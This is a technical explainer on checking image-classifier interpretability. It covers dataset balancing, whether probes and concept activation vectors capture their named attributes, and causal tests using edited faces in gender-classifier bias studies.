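The balanced set of 160 faces wastes data. A regression on all 1,000 faces estimates colour's effect on the logit as precisely as a balanced set of 574 would, so the standard error from the 160 faces is almost twice as large. Weighting all 1,000 faces wastes much less. If each of the 40 blond faces with short hair counts 2.6 times, and the other three groups get suitable weights, colour and length become uncorrelated while 20% of the faces are still blond and 48% still have long hair. The weighted set has an effective sample size of about 870. Colour's share is then 0 and long hair's is 0.69 by every measure. However, a few odd pictures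 among those 40 faces could have a large influence on the result.

Selecting images can also change which population an average describes. Half of the people in the set of 160 are blond, and the classifier may never be used on such a population. Weighting the images to preserve the original proportions avoids most of this problem, though short-haired blond people still count for more than they did before the selection.

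Rane and colleagues used balancing to check the age network. For each suspect attribute, they drew two sets of people with the same distribution of ages and removed the attribute's correlation with age in only one of them. A network that used the attribute as a stand-in for age should make larger errors on that set. For six attributes, the average error differed between the sets by at most 0.07 years, and none of the differences was significant. Unlike ICON, this test measures errors directly and requires no rule for dividing variance. However, it removes only one correlation at a time, so attributes that are correlated with each other remain correlated.

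Balancing is impossible when some combinations of attributes don't occur. Rane and colleagues could not build a balanced set for employment status because there were no retired people in the youngest age groups. A regression would still have produced a coefficient by extrapolating from older people, and nothing in the output would have shown this. Empty combinations also become unavoidable as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so a set of 1,000 faces would leave at least 24 of them empty.

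## Checking that a probe has found the attribute it is named after

Regression and balancing can separate attributes that have labels, but a probe can also pick up unlabelled features that occur with its attribute, such as the grass around a horse. Every later step that uses the probe's direction will then attribute the classifier's behaviour to the wrong feature. In one case, linear probes attributed importance to a microscope artefact that was absent from the network's training images.

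A probe can have high accuracy even if it responds to a different attribute that often occurs with the one it is named after. In the invented set of 1,000 faces, 80% of blond people and 40% of the others have long hair. A "blond" probe that responded only to hair length would correctly classify 70% of a test set with equal numbers of blond and other faces.

### Probes that never saw the attribute

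Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use the term concept alignment for the degree to which a CAV captures the intended attribute. To test how well a probe's accuracy indicates concept alignment, they used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they fitted a logistic probe to features from the first block of the network's last stage, using 50 images with the object and 50 without.

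They then ran the probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it. For "car", these false positives tended to show roads and buildings. They trained a second probe to separate the false positives from ordinary images without the object, so its training set contained no examples of the object. On test sets of 100 images with the object and 100 without, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original probes. An accuracy of 81% is therefore much weaker evidence that a probe has found the object than a comparison with the 50% from guessing would suggest.

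The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Ordinary probes for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the second probe's accuracy, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first. Images that score highly along a direction tend to differ from other images along that direction, so the second probe would partly resemble the first even if the first had found exactly the right attribute. Some false positives may also share real features with the object, as a cat shares fur and four legs with a dog. But a probe trained without images of the object can evidently reach 74% accuracy, so accuracy near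 that level doesn't establish that a probe has found the object.

### Why 100 images can always be separated

For a standard-sized picture, the block's output has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 features at each, or 100,352 in all. To classify 100 training images correctly, it is enough to find weights that satisfy 100 equations,

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for images with the attribute and −1 for the others. There are 100,353 unknowns, so infinitely many solutions exist unless the features of some images are exact combinations of the features of others. This is true for any labels, even ones that come from tossing a coin. As expected, all 148 of the training sets were perfectly separable.

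A probe could fit random labels with far fewer features. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) restate Thomas Cover's classic result that, in large samples, a linear rule can almost certainly separate randomly labelled points once there are more than half as many features as points. Averaging the block's output over positions leaves 2,048 features, so random labels would remain separable up to about 4,096 images. Candès and Sur also show that, for normally distributed features, the limit rises to about four images per feature when 90% of the labels are the same, so a probe for a rare attribute could fit random labels on about 8,000 images.

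When a set of weights can put every training image on the correct side, logistic regression has no finite best solution. Doubling those weights raises the probability of the correct label for every image, so the fit keeps improving. The weights grow until the software stops, so their size has no meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore kept only the direction of the weights.

The probe's direction also depends on the fitting algorithm, because many directions separate the images. Stochastic gradient descent approaches the direction with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest image. Adam, another common algorithm, gave weights with a clearly different distribution. A penalty keeps the weights finite but, as with ridge regression, also affects the direction.

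A probe with the widest margin hasn't necessarily found the right attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe can give weight to a correlated attribute even when the intended attribute's own features would classify every image correctly. The correlated attribute only has to predict the intended one for the images nearest the boundary.

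For example, suppose each face has one feature for hair colour and one for hair length. Blond faces lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the others at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Colour alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1. The direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights colour and length equally, separates them with a margin of 1.41. The faces nearest the colour-only boundary have the usual combination of colour and length, so using length moves them further from the boundary. The exceptions move closer, but their colour values are extreme enough to keep them 1.41 away.

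### Repeating the fit with other images

The easiest check is to refit the probe with new random seeds and new images. A probe fails if its direction varies widely between fits or if the classifier's response changes sign.

To get a stable direction from a fixed number of random images, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many of the images as possible. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the scores. Their analysis holds the examples of the attribute fixed, so it covers only the noise from the random images. Researchers should also resample the examples of the attribute, which are scarcer and may nearly all share a second attribute.

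Refitting a probe on new samples from the same collection can't reveal that it has picked up another attribute that commonly appears with the named one throughout that collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for the same 32 attributes on the ADE20k and Pascal collections. On average, the probes ranked an image with the attribute above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same attribute had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and for "bag" it was 0.006. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because many different directions can separate the images. Fitting two probes to separate halves of one collection would show how much.

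The images without the attribute matter as much as those with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector. With the difference of means, its average is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average features of images with and without the attribute, and its covariance is

$$\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

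where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of the two groups' features, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of images. More images reduce the covariance but don't change the average, which depends on the kind of images a researcher chooses as negatives.

The 1,000 faces show how much the choice can matter. The classifier's logit rises by 3 for long hair and ignores colour. Keeping the same 200 blond faces and changing only the negatives gives these results:

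| Faces used as "not blond" | Difference of means (length, colour) | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| All 800 | (0.4, 1) | +1.2 |
| Only those with short hair | (0.8, 1) | +2.4 |
| Only those with long hair | (−0.2, 1) | −0.6 |
| 80% with long hair, like the blond faces | (0, 1) | 0 |

The TCAV score for blond hair would be 100% in the first two rows and 0% in the third. Schnoor and colleagues also built an attack that manipulated a CAV for a ResNet-18 to push the responses of three classes towards chosen signs. The attack works on the features directly and is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary choice of photographs would change a score.

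Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found problems with common ways of choosing negative images. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for clinical signs such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin images as negatives, the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%, but the CAVs for opposite signs often became most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures and zero or less with all the others.

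Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this happened because the opposite signs had the same negative examples, and they conclude that neither set of CAVs for the clinical signs could give meaningful TCAV scores. Both probes may have learned to detect whether any vascular structures were visible. Comparing regular structures with irregular ones would be a better way to find a direction for regularity.

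### Random directions and shuffled labels

The usual test for a TCAV score assumes that random directions have an average score of 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead measure this baseline at each layer, using CAVs fitted to separate one set of random images from another. An attribute fails their test if its score is no more extreme than those of the random directions.

Training a probe on shuffled labels provides a similar baseline for accuracy. Its accuracy on held-out images should fall to the level of guessing. Training accuracy can't be used for this check because a probe with 100 images and 100,352 features will fit the shuffled labels perfectly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that passed this check, on networks that process sequences of symbols. On a task where guessing gives 50%, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while those trained on real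 labels scored at least 99.97%.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a stricter check, a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary one random label wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task in new sentences by recognising individual words. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. For a collection with several photographs of each person, the equivalent control would give each person one random label. A high score would mean that the probe could recognise individuals, which might also explain its success with "blond".

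Subtracting the control score can change which layer looks best. In the same study, a linear probe scored slightly higher on the first layer of the language network ELMo (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Selectivity depends on the features as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used a network with random weights.

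*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the features genuinely encode the property. That goes too far when a companion attribute predicts the property. The "blond" probe that responds only to hair length would easily pass this check, scoring 70% with real labels and 50% with shuffled ones, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and hair length.

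### Images where the attribute and its companions come apart

The hair-length probe would misclassify every blond person with short hair and every person with long hair of another colour. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues created similar cases for objects by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that didn't contain the object. They call accuracy on these images hard accuracy. Over five repeats, the ordinary probes averaged 82.9% on the original images and 55.1% on the edited ones, not far above guessing.

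Some of this drop may have come from the editing. Each position in a late layer depends on a wide area of the picture, so a new background also changes the features at the object's position. Unedited photographs of horses on beaches would be a better test, but they are rare.

Another approach is to fit probes for attributes suspected of occurring alongside the named one, and compare the probes' directions. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second attribute if it also separates images with that attribute from images without it. They trained networks on Elements, a set of synthetic images of shapes with different colours and textures. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost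 as similar as CAVs fitted repeatedly for the same attribute.

Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. When only triangles could be red in the dataset, red had a high score for "striped triangle", a category that depends only on shape and texture. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used colour. Perfect classification shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise the logit of a triangle that it would have recognised anyway. Red squares would help to test this, but that version of the dataset had none.

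Comparing CAVs can also show that a direction encodes more than the attribute it is named after. CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities, so the direction for red also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

### Finding the regions that drive the probe

A probe's score is a sum over positions in the picture, so one can see where it comes from. With $P$ positions, the contribution of position $p$ is

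$$\phi_p = \frac{b}{P} + \sum_c w_{c,p}\, h_{c,p}$$

where $c$ runs over the features at that position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues display these contributions as a map on the image. The probe for "car" often responded to wheels and to the road below them. For "building", many probes responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a way of checking for sky. The corner cue was hard to see with other methods, such as looking at the images with the highest scores.

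A probe fails this check if much of its score comes from outside the object. The map has limited resolution for the same reason that a new background affects the object's features. The map also can't separate hair colour from hair length.

The weights can depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the weight vector at each position and call these lengths the CAV's spatial norms. When all the examples of stripes were on the left, the norms were large on the left and close to zero elsewhere, so the direction represented "stripes on the left". In the melanoma network, the norms for dark borders were high only along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images improved the probe's accuracy but had little effect on the norms.

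An attribute's position in the image can also matter to the classifier. In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the one for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random directions. This difference would not have been visible with a single CAV for stripes.

### Comparing layers

Nicolson and colleagues asked when two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on the network. Let $f$ be the function that computes the later layer's features from the earlier layer's features $h$. A step $v_1$ in the earlier layer is equivalent to a step $v_2$ in the later one if, for every $h$,

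$$f(h + v_1) = f(h) + v_2$$

They proved that, for smooth $f$, this requires $f$ to be the sum of a linear function and a function with period $v_1$. A real network is very unlikely to satisfy this condition, so some disagreement between layers is normal, but a change of sign is more serious.

A concept's measured influence on a category changed between layers even where the probes were accurate. In Elements, probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, but the CAV for "cross" had a positive influence on one category at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. Results from the penultimate layer suggested that stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard", but those from earlier layers suggested that stripes had no effect.

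The agreement score is $|2(q - 0.5)|$, where $q$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random baseline. It is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but the agreement score was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

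Testing a probe on classes where the answer is known helps in choosing a layer. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues checked whether the direction for "dog" gave them higher TCAV scores than other categories. The scores were about 70% for the breeds and close to 50% for most other categories. Several late layers showed no clear difference, which the researchers explain as poor alignment, since attributes generally become easier to separate in later layers. The layer with the most accurate probe could therefore be badly aligned. Agreement between layers doesn't prove alignment either, because they may all encode the same correlated attribute.

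### Which probes are better aligned

Besides the logistic probe and the difference of means, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested probes that use outlines of the objects. A segmentation probe learns to predict at each position whether the object is there. A mixed probe averages the directions of the logistic and segmentation probes. The team also fitted a pooled version of each type, which uses the same weights at every position and so has 1/49 as many weights.

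| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Share of positive contributions on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Logistic, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
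| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Pooling improved both kinds of accuracy for every type in the table. The pooled mixed probe is the best compromise, but the highest hard accuracy was only 60.7%. The segmentation score, in the last column, is hard to judge without knowing how much of the picture the objects fill. If the objects fill 15% of the picture on average, contributions spread evenly over it would score about 15%.

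The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, as expected, because its direction includes whatever tends to accompany the attribute. More data didn't help. If 99 of 100 pictures of horses show grass, the one without grass hardly changes the average, but a logistic probe can adjust its boundary to fit that picture. The difference of means was still a good choice when there were very few images.

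Their remaining measure is augmentation robustness. It tests whether the probe's score stays the same under changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the picture or removing its colour. If $\Delta h_i$ is the resulting change in the features of image $i$ and $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the measure is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta h_i|}{\lVert \Delta h_i \rVert}$$

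The probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for robustness, but a high score is not evidence that a probe is good. A random direction in a space of 100,352 features is nearly at right angles to any given change, so it would score about 0.997, higher than any of the probes without pooling. A low score can still reveal a bad probe.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried repairing a CAV by subtracting its component along the false-positive direction. This made roads and vegetation much less prominent in synthetic images generated to match the CAV for "car". But if the false positives share real features with the object, the subtraction will also remove some of those features. Training on more images that show the companion without the attribute, such as empty roads, may be safer.

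### Whether a correlated direction is good enough

A misaligned direction may still be useful for predicting the classifier's output, and on similar images it may predict it very well. The "blond" probe that responds only to hair length would predict the invented classifier's logit far better than real hair colour does. But a report that blond hair raises the logit by 3 would be false.

The error matters when someone applies the probe's name to other images. Suppose that in a new collection only 20% of blond people and 60% of the others have long hair. The average logit would then be 1.2 lower for blond people than for the others, even though the report said that blond hair raises it.

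Checking the probe also matters to anyone who uses it to correct the classifier. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. Because gender and profession are correlated, the direction found by a gender probe is partly aligned with profession. Removing that direction from the features mixes gender and profession information, which makes the fair classifier unfair.

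A researcher can still describe such a direction as capturing whatever distinguishes blond faces from the chosen negatives in a particular collection. To claim that hair colour causes the classifier's output, they would need evidence that the output changes when only hair colour changes.

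## Testing the verdict by changing the image or the network

To find out whether an attribute affects the output, a researcher can change it in the image and rerun the classifier, or change the network's features and recompute the logit. Either method can mislead if it changes more than the attribute. Studies of gender classifiers show the difference intervention makes, as they first found that errors correlated with hair length and then edited faces.

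### A gap that hair length might explain

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial gender classifiers were much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women or on men. Their test images were portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues assembled a similar set of 1,204 portraits to look for the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). IBM's Watson classifier was 82.5% accurate on the dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% accurate on every other group.

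Most of the dark-skinned women it misclassified had short hair, so the team labelled the hair length of every woman in the set.

| Accuracy of the Watson classifier | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

They hypothesised that the network uses hair length as a sign of gender. In this set, 72% of dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of light-skinned women. A network that relied on hair length would therefore make more mistakes on dark-skinned women even if it ignored skin colour. The men couldn't help to test this because they all had short hair.

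Hair length seems to be only part of the explanation, since the table shows accuracy 15 points lower for dark-skinned women with short hair than for light-skinned women with short hair. By these figures, if only 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, the gap between dark- and light-skinned women would have shrunk from about 15 points to 11. However, the paper's numbers don't fully agree. It also reports that 29 of the 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair, which implies accuracies of about 81% for short hair and 93% for long.

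No tool available in 2018 could convincingly change a hairstyle without altering the face, so Muthukumar and colleagues removed the hair instead. They trained new classifiers on celebrity photographs and tested them on portraits cropped to show only the face.

| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, whole portrait | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
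| Face only, Watson features | 66.3% | 80.6% | 91.5% | 96.9% |
| Face only, ResNet-50 features | 82.5% | 97.6% | 95.5% | 97.2% |

The gap between the two groups of women was still 14 or 15 points, and they concluded that hair is unimportant. The result supports only the claim that features other than hair can produce such a gap. A classifier that is never shown hair has to rely on the face, so its errors, like the retraining check on brain scans, are only indirect evidence about the original network.

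They could change skin colour directly by adjusting brightness, which accounted for almost all the variation in skin tone across the portraits. They lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women and darkened that of the light-skinned women. Shifting the brightness of all the skin by the same amount hardly changed the average "male" score of the dark-skinned women (the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.013 to 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1). A more realistic method of lightening lowered the score slightly (−0.071 to −0.003).

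The paper describes the effect of skin colour as minimal, which is a fair description of the average effect. But realistic lightening corrected the classifier's answer for nine of the 212 dark-skinned women, about a quarter of its mistakes on this group. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers became wrong after lightening, so the net gain may be smaller.

Finally, they looked for the smallest part of each portrait that still produced the same classification. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. They suggest that make-up and differences in facial structure between ethnic groups explain the remaining gap. This is a reasonable guess, but the analysis used a third, much smaller network, and nobody edited the lips or cheeks to see whether the errors went away.

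### Making faces to order

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) changed hair length in images of faces using StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic photograph of a person who doesn't exist. Changing the numbers changes the face, so they had to find the change that makes the hair longer.

They generated 5,000 faces and paid people online to rate each one for perceived gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling and hair length. They then fitted linear models that predict each attribute from $z$. These are linear probes, fitted to the generator instead of the classifier. The weights $n_j$ for attribute $j$ give a direction in which to move $z$.

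These directions had the usual problem with correlated attributes. Moving $z$ towards shorter hair also made the face look more masculine. The team therefore replaced each $n_j$ with a direction $v_j$ at right angles to the weights of every other attribute, so that $n_k \cdot v_j = 0$ for $k \neq j$. A step of length $t$ along $v_j$ then leaves the predicted value of every other attribute unchanged:

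$$n_k \cdot (z + t v_j) + b_k = n_k \cdot z + b_k$$

Suppose the weights are $(0.8, 0.6)$ for hair length and $(0, 1)$ for gender. One step along the hair-length weights raises the gender prediction by 0.6. A step along $(1, 0)$ raises the hair-length prediction by 0.8 and doesn't affect the gender prediction. With this correction, changing hair length no longer visibly changed the gender of the face.

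The correction covers only labelled attributes, and only as far as a linear model can predict them. The algorithm printed in the paper also falls slightly short of the stated aim. It makes the new directions perpendicular to one another, so each $v_j$ is perpendicular to the weights of the attributes before it in the list, but not to the weights of those after it.

For the main experiment, the team picked 1,000 random starting points and made eight faces from each, one for every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female gender. People rated these 8,000 faces too, because the generator sometimes missed its target. In one case, raters saw a man in a picture that should have shown a woman. The study always treated the raters' judgement as correct. The 520,000 ratings in the study took about ten hours and cost about $6,000, at 1.2 cents each.

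The team dropped faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin colour or hair length, and then dropped children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces. This broke up many of the sets of eight, so the analysis compared groups of faces rather than matched pairs.

### Which attributes went with errors

They wanted to estimate the average treatment effect, a quantity from medical and social statistics. It is the average change in an outcome when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same, so it has the same form as aggregate dependence, but with the classifier's error in place of its logit. In a perfectly controlled experiment, a good estimate is the classifier's error rate on faces with the attribute minus its error rate on faces without it.

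Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on CelebA's celebrity photographs and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be less skewed. On real portraits of members of parliament, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired than long-haired women. Among faces of the same gender and hair length, skin colour made no consistent difference.

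The sets were not perfectly matched, so the team also ran a logistic regression of error on all the labelled attributes. It had 17 yes-or-no variables: two each for facial hair, gender, hair length, make-up and skin colour, three for expression and four for age. The paper gives the coefficients as a bar chart without numbers, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Balakrishnan and colleagues list the variables in order of the size of their coefficients, and the attributes come in this order:

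1. Facial hair
2. Gender
3. Hair length
4. Make-up
5. Age and expression, with their levels interleaved (senior first, neutral expression last)
6. Skin colour

They report significant effects for facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age, and a negligible effect for skin colour. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by 2.7, which would raise the error rate from 10% to 23%, for example. Short and long hair have separate coefficients, so the estimated effect of lengthening the hair is the difference between those coefficients.

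### When the coefficients are causal

Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for reading a coefficient as an average treatment effect:

- A linear model describes the relationship reasonably well.
- The model includes every relevant attribute, so there are no hidden confounders.
- The model leaves out attributes that the attribute in question itself influences, because they could absorb some of its effect.

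Linearity was already doubtful for age. For example, the classifier trained on CelebA often misclassified baby boys as girls, which is one reason the team removed children from the analysis.

The earrings clearly violate the second condition. After collecting all the ratings, the team noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. If earrings make the classifiers more likely to predict "woman", they would have lowered the error rate for dark-skinned women in particular. This omitted-variable bias could hide a real effect of dark skin, so it matters for the study's main finding.

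The third condition is hard to meet because the regression includes perceived gender. Raters may be more likely to see a woman when the hair is long, in which case holding perceived gender constant removes part of the effect of hair length. Facial hair is another difficulty, because the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The regression can adjust for this because the raters had labelled beards, but a simple comparison of short-haired and long-haired men can't. The beards may have helped the classifiers recognise the long-haired men, which the team suggests is a likely reason why longer hair didn't raise the error rate for men.

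### Errors are not scores

This regression modelled errors rather than the classifier's score, so opposite effects on women's and men's errors could have cancelled out. That is unlikely for skin colour, which made no consistent difference among women alone. But a change in score also affects the error rate only if the score crosses the cut-off between "male" and "female".

The cut-off also affects the coefficient for gender, because moving it changes which faces the classifier gets wrong, even though the logits stay the same. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, most errors were on women. The cut-off that minimised errors overall was 0.8.

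The same pictures could have been used to measure aggregate dependence directly. Each set of eight contains four pairs that were meant to differ only in hair length, so 1,000 sets give 4,000 pairs. The average difference in logit within these pairs would estimate the effect of hair length on the score, though side effects such as beards would also influence the estimate. This calculation would not require the true gender of any face.

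The result for skin colour is compatible with the finding that gender classifiers misclassify real dark-skinned women more often. It suggests that skin tone alone isn't the reason, which agrees with the earlier experiment on real portraits. Facial structure remains a possible explanation. StyleGAN2 tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, so a face with darkened skin may have kept features that are less common among women of African descent. If the classifiers' mistakes depend on facial structure, changing only the skin tone would not reveal it.

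How to repair a classifier depends on what explains its errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races to the training set, whereas the error rates on real portraits suggest adding more dark-skinned women. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan extended the approach from gender classification to face recognition.

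### Newer editors and their side effects

Editing tools have improved since 2020, but unwanted changes remain a problem. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) tested a smile classifier using a direction for make-up learned from many labelled faces, and found that edits along this direction also changed face shape and facial hair. They recommend letting a person make each edit by hand and reject the bad ones. This way, they found that darker skin pushed the classifier towards "not smiling" and more make-up pushed it towards "smiling", even when the mouth hardly changed. Hand editing is good for discovering that an attribute can matter, but it is less suited to estimating its average effect, because the person choosing the edits may favour striking ones.

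Most recent editors are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, used one to add attributes such as a beard to photographs and ranked the attributes by their effect on a classifier. They describe an earlier measure of influence:

$$I(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| f(x_i') - f(x_i) \right|$$

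Here $f$ is the logit and $x_i'$ is image $x_i$ after the edit for attribute $s$. The absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also gives every edit some influence, because redrawing a photograph changes the logit slightly even if the attribute is irrelevant. A control edit that redraws the image without changing any attribute would show how much of $I(s)$ to discount. Kazimi and colleagues' method, DiffEx, uses the average score after the edit. On the same starting images, this ranks attributes in the same order as the average change in score and preserves the sign.

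Restricting an edit to one region reduces side effects. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses such edits in a test on 160 CelebA faces. The researchers painted strokes of hair colour where hair should grow, or strokes of background colour where it should disappear. A diffusion model turned the strokes into realistic hair or background without altering the rest of the picture, and the researchers counted how many predictions flipped. This method could separate hair length from a beard, but not from hair colour.

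The most informative edits are often the hardest to make. Separating the effect of beards from that of gender requires pictures of women with beards, which CelebA hardly contains. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two diffusion editors on this task. One pasted beards onto women's faces with visible artefacts and flipped the classifier's decision in 75% of cases. The other had learned that the combination is rare and left the faces mostly unchanged. The artefacts could have caused the flips in the first case, and the mostly unchanged faces in the second could make it seem that beards have no effect.

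Text-guided editors also change things that nobody asked for. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six of them on about 1,000 celebrity photographs. The editors made an average of 25 extra changes per 100 instructions, often changing hair colour when the instruction concerned only hairstyle. This is probably an underestimate, because the count covered hair, hats, glasses and head direction, but not make-up or expression. Almost all the editors made more extra changes to dark-skinned men and older people. A classifier could therefore seem more sensitive to hairstyle in dark-skinned men because the editor had changed more in their pictures.

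Suppose an editor that dyes hair blond also turns short hair long in one face in ten. The invented classifier, which adds 3 to its logit for long hair and ignores colour, would then show an average rise of 0.3, and dyeing would appear to have an effect. If people label the edited faces, a regression of the change in logit on the changes in both attributes gives the correct effects of 0 for colour and 3 for length. This is why the second round of ratings in the study of generated faces was worth collecting.

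In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) try to avoid side effects by changing one component of an image at a time. Older methods move the image straight towards the other side of the classifier's decision boundary, so for a blond-hair classifier they may change hair colour, make-up and gender together. Bender and colleagues move the features of a frozen network along a single direction and use a diffusion model to generate the resulting image. They accept an edit as evidence only if it flips the classifier's decision and measurably changes the intended component.

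Looking at the edited pictures can also correct a direction's name. In a test on a classifier that separates railway freight cars from passenger cars, an automatic method had named one direction "tracks". The edits showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture. Edits that flip the classifier's decision show that it can depend on this kind of view. They don't show how much the logit changes on average, because edits that don't flip the decision aren't counted.

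### Removing the units that a probe likes best

Interventions on the network itself can show which features the output depends on, and they don't need an editor. The simplest is ablation, which sets the output of chosen units to zero. A unit is a single entry in a layer's list of features.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, used ablation to test whether the units that best allow a linear probe to predict a category are also the ones the network relies on to classify it. In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet, they divided each layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and magnitude. A unit's selectivity is its average activation for images of the category minus its average for other images. Its magnitude is its average activation for all images. For each group, they fitted a probe to predict the category, then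 ablated the group and recorded how many places the correct category fell in the network's ranking.

Probes were most accurate on units that were strongly selective for or against the category. Ablation did the most damage when the units were both selective for the category and highly active. Removing that group from one layer of AlexNet lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while removing many other groups with high probe accuracy did little or no damage. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, other groups mattered as well.

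So the accuracy of a probe on a set of units is a poor guide to how much damage their removal will do. It would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't use the harmless units, however, for two reasons:

- Units that are selective against a category are relatively quiet on images of that category. The test used only such images, so setting these units to zero may have changed very little. They could still help the network to reject the category for other images, and a rise in false positives on those images would reveal it.
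- Other units may carry the same information, so the network can manage without any one group.

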